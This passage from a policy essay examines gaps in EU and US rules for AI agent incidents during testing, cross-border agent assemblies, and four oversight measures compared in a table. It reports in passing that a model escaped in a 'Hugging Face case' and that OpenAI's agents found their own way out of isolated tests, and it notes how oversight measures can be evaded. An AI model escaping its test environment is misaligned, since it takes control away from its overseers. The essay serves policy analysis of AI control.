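A European Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers dispute that the Act reaches this far. Four members of the European Parliament also argue that the rules don't cover research and testing. Even if the Commission wins this argument, a rule that applies only after an escape is a weak basis for requiring safeguards beforehand.

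The American proposals leave a similar gap. According to Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, they don't cover incidents during testing and training that are serious but pose no imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing, the FRONTIER Act's suspension power requires a catastrophic risk, and the American AI Security Act's reviews come just before release.

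A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would cover part of this gap. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a federal AI center would track how well AI systems can research and develop later models. This monitoring would help the government follow the trend, but it would not stop a particular test.

A law could instead apply when a laboratory gives an unsupervised agent a connection to anything outside the company. This would cover many dangerous tests without requiring a license for every experiment. It would also have to cover supposedly isolated tests, because OpenAI's agents found their own way out. Inspectors would therefore need to check the isolation.

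### Assemblies that cross borders or firms

The theater's scheduler could combine a planner from a French company, a search service from an American one, a memory store from an Indian one and an execution service from a German one. Each country's regulator could demand records from the company on its own territory, but no single company's records would reveal the scheduler.

A shared task number could let an investigator with all four logs reconstruct the week. The scheduler would attach the same number to every request, and each service would copy it into its log. Engineers already trace requests through the parts of large websites this way. But the scheduler would have to create the number, all four companies would have to record it, and their regulators would have to exchange the logs. The number would also make it easier to track what ordinary customers do, so the law would need to limit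 who could combine the records.

Governments don't always share access to even a single model. After US export control orders, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The EU can pressure foreign companies that sell in its market. Chinese companies were among those that received its August requests, but a company with no European customers has less reason to answer.

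Germany could still require the execution service to limit vouchers, even if nobody identified the other three vendors. But this works only if the harmful action passes through a service in a country that has such a rule.

### How the four alternatives compare

The ratings below are judgments about a known company that uses a hosted model. If the system ran on private hardware, nobody could count its tokens from outside, so inspectors would have to rely more on banks and other services the system uses.

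| Rule | What someone must observe | Who can observe it | How easily a firm can avoid it | How soon someone would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on autonomy combined with generality | Training computation, range of tasks, permissions and human involvement | The developer and cloud operator for training; the business user for the rest | **Mixed.** A giant training run is hard to hide because it needs many chips, but a customer can easily add a loop | **Early or very late.** Chip use can reveal a training run before it ends, but an added loop may stay hidden until it does harm |
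| Human approval | An approval that matches each consequential action, and signs that the reviewer read it | The business user, and the bank or other service that acts | **Easy.** Staff can click "approve" without reading, although a bank can make the click itself hard to skip | **Immediately or after months.** A bank can reject a payment without approval, but only an inspection is likely to reveal careless reviews |
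| Run budget | Steps, tokens and money used since a person last reviewed the work | The API provider for tokens; the bank for money; the business user for steps | **Hard for money, easy for steps.** One bank account counts every payment, but a new session can restart a step counter | **Within seconds.** An outside counter blocks the next action, unless the firm has moved the work to another provider |
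| Whole-system testing | The exact configuration, its test results and every later change | An outside auditor with access to the business user's settings | **Fairly easy.** A firm can pass with safe settings and add a tool the next day | **Slowly.** The change may stay hidden until the next audit, unless a connected service reports it |
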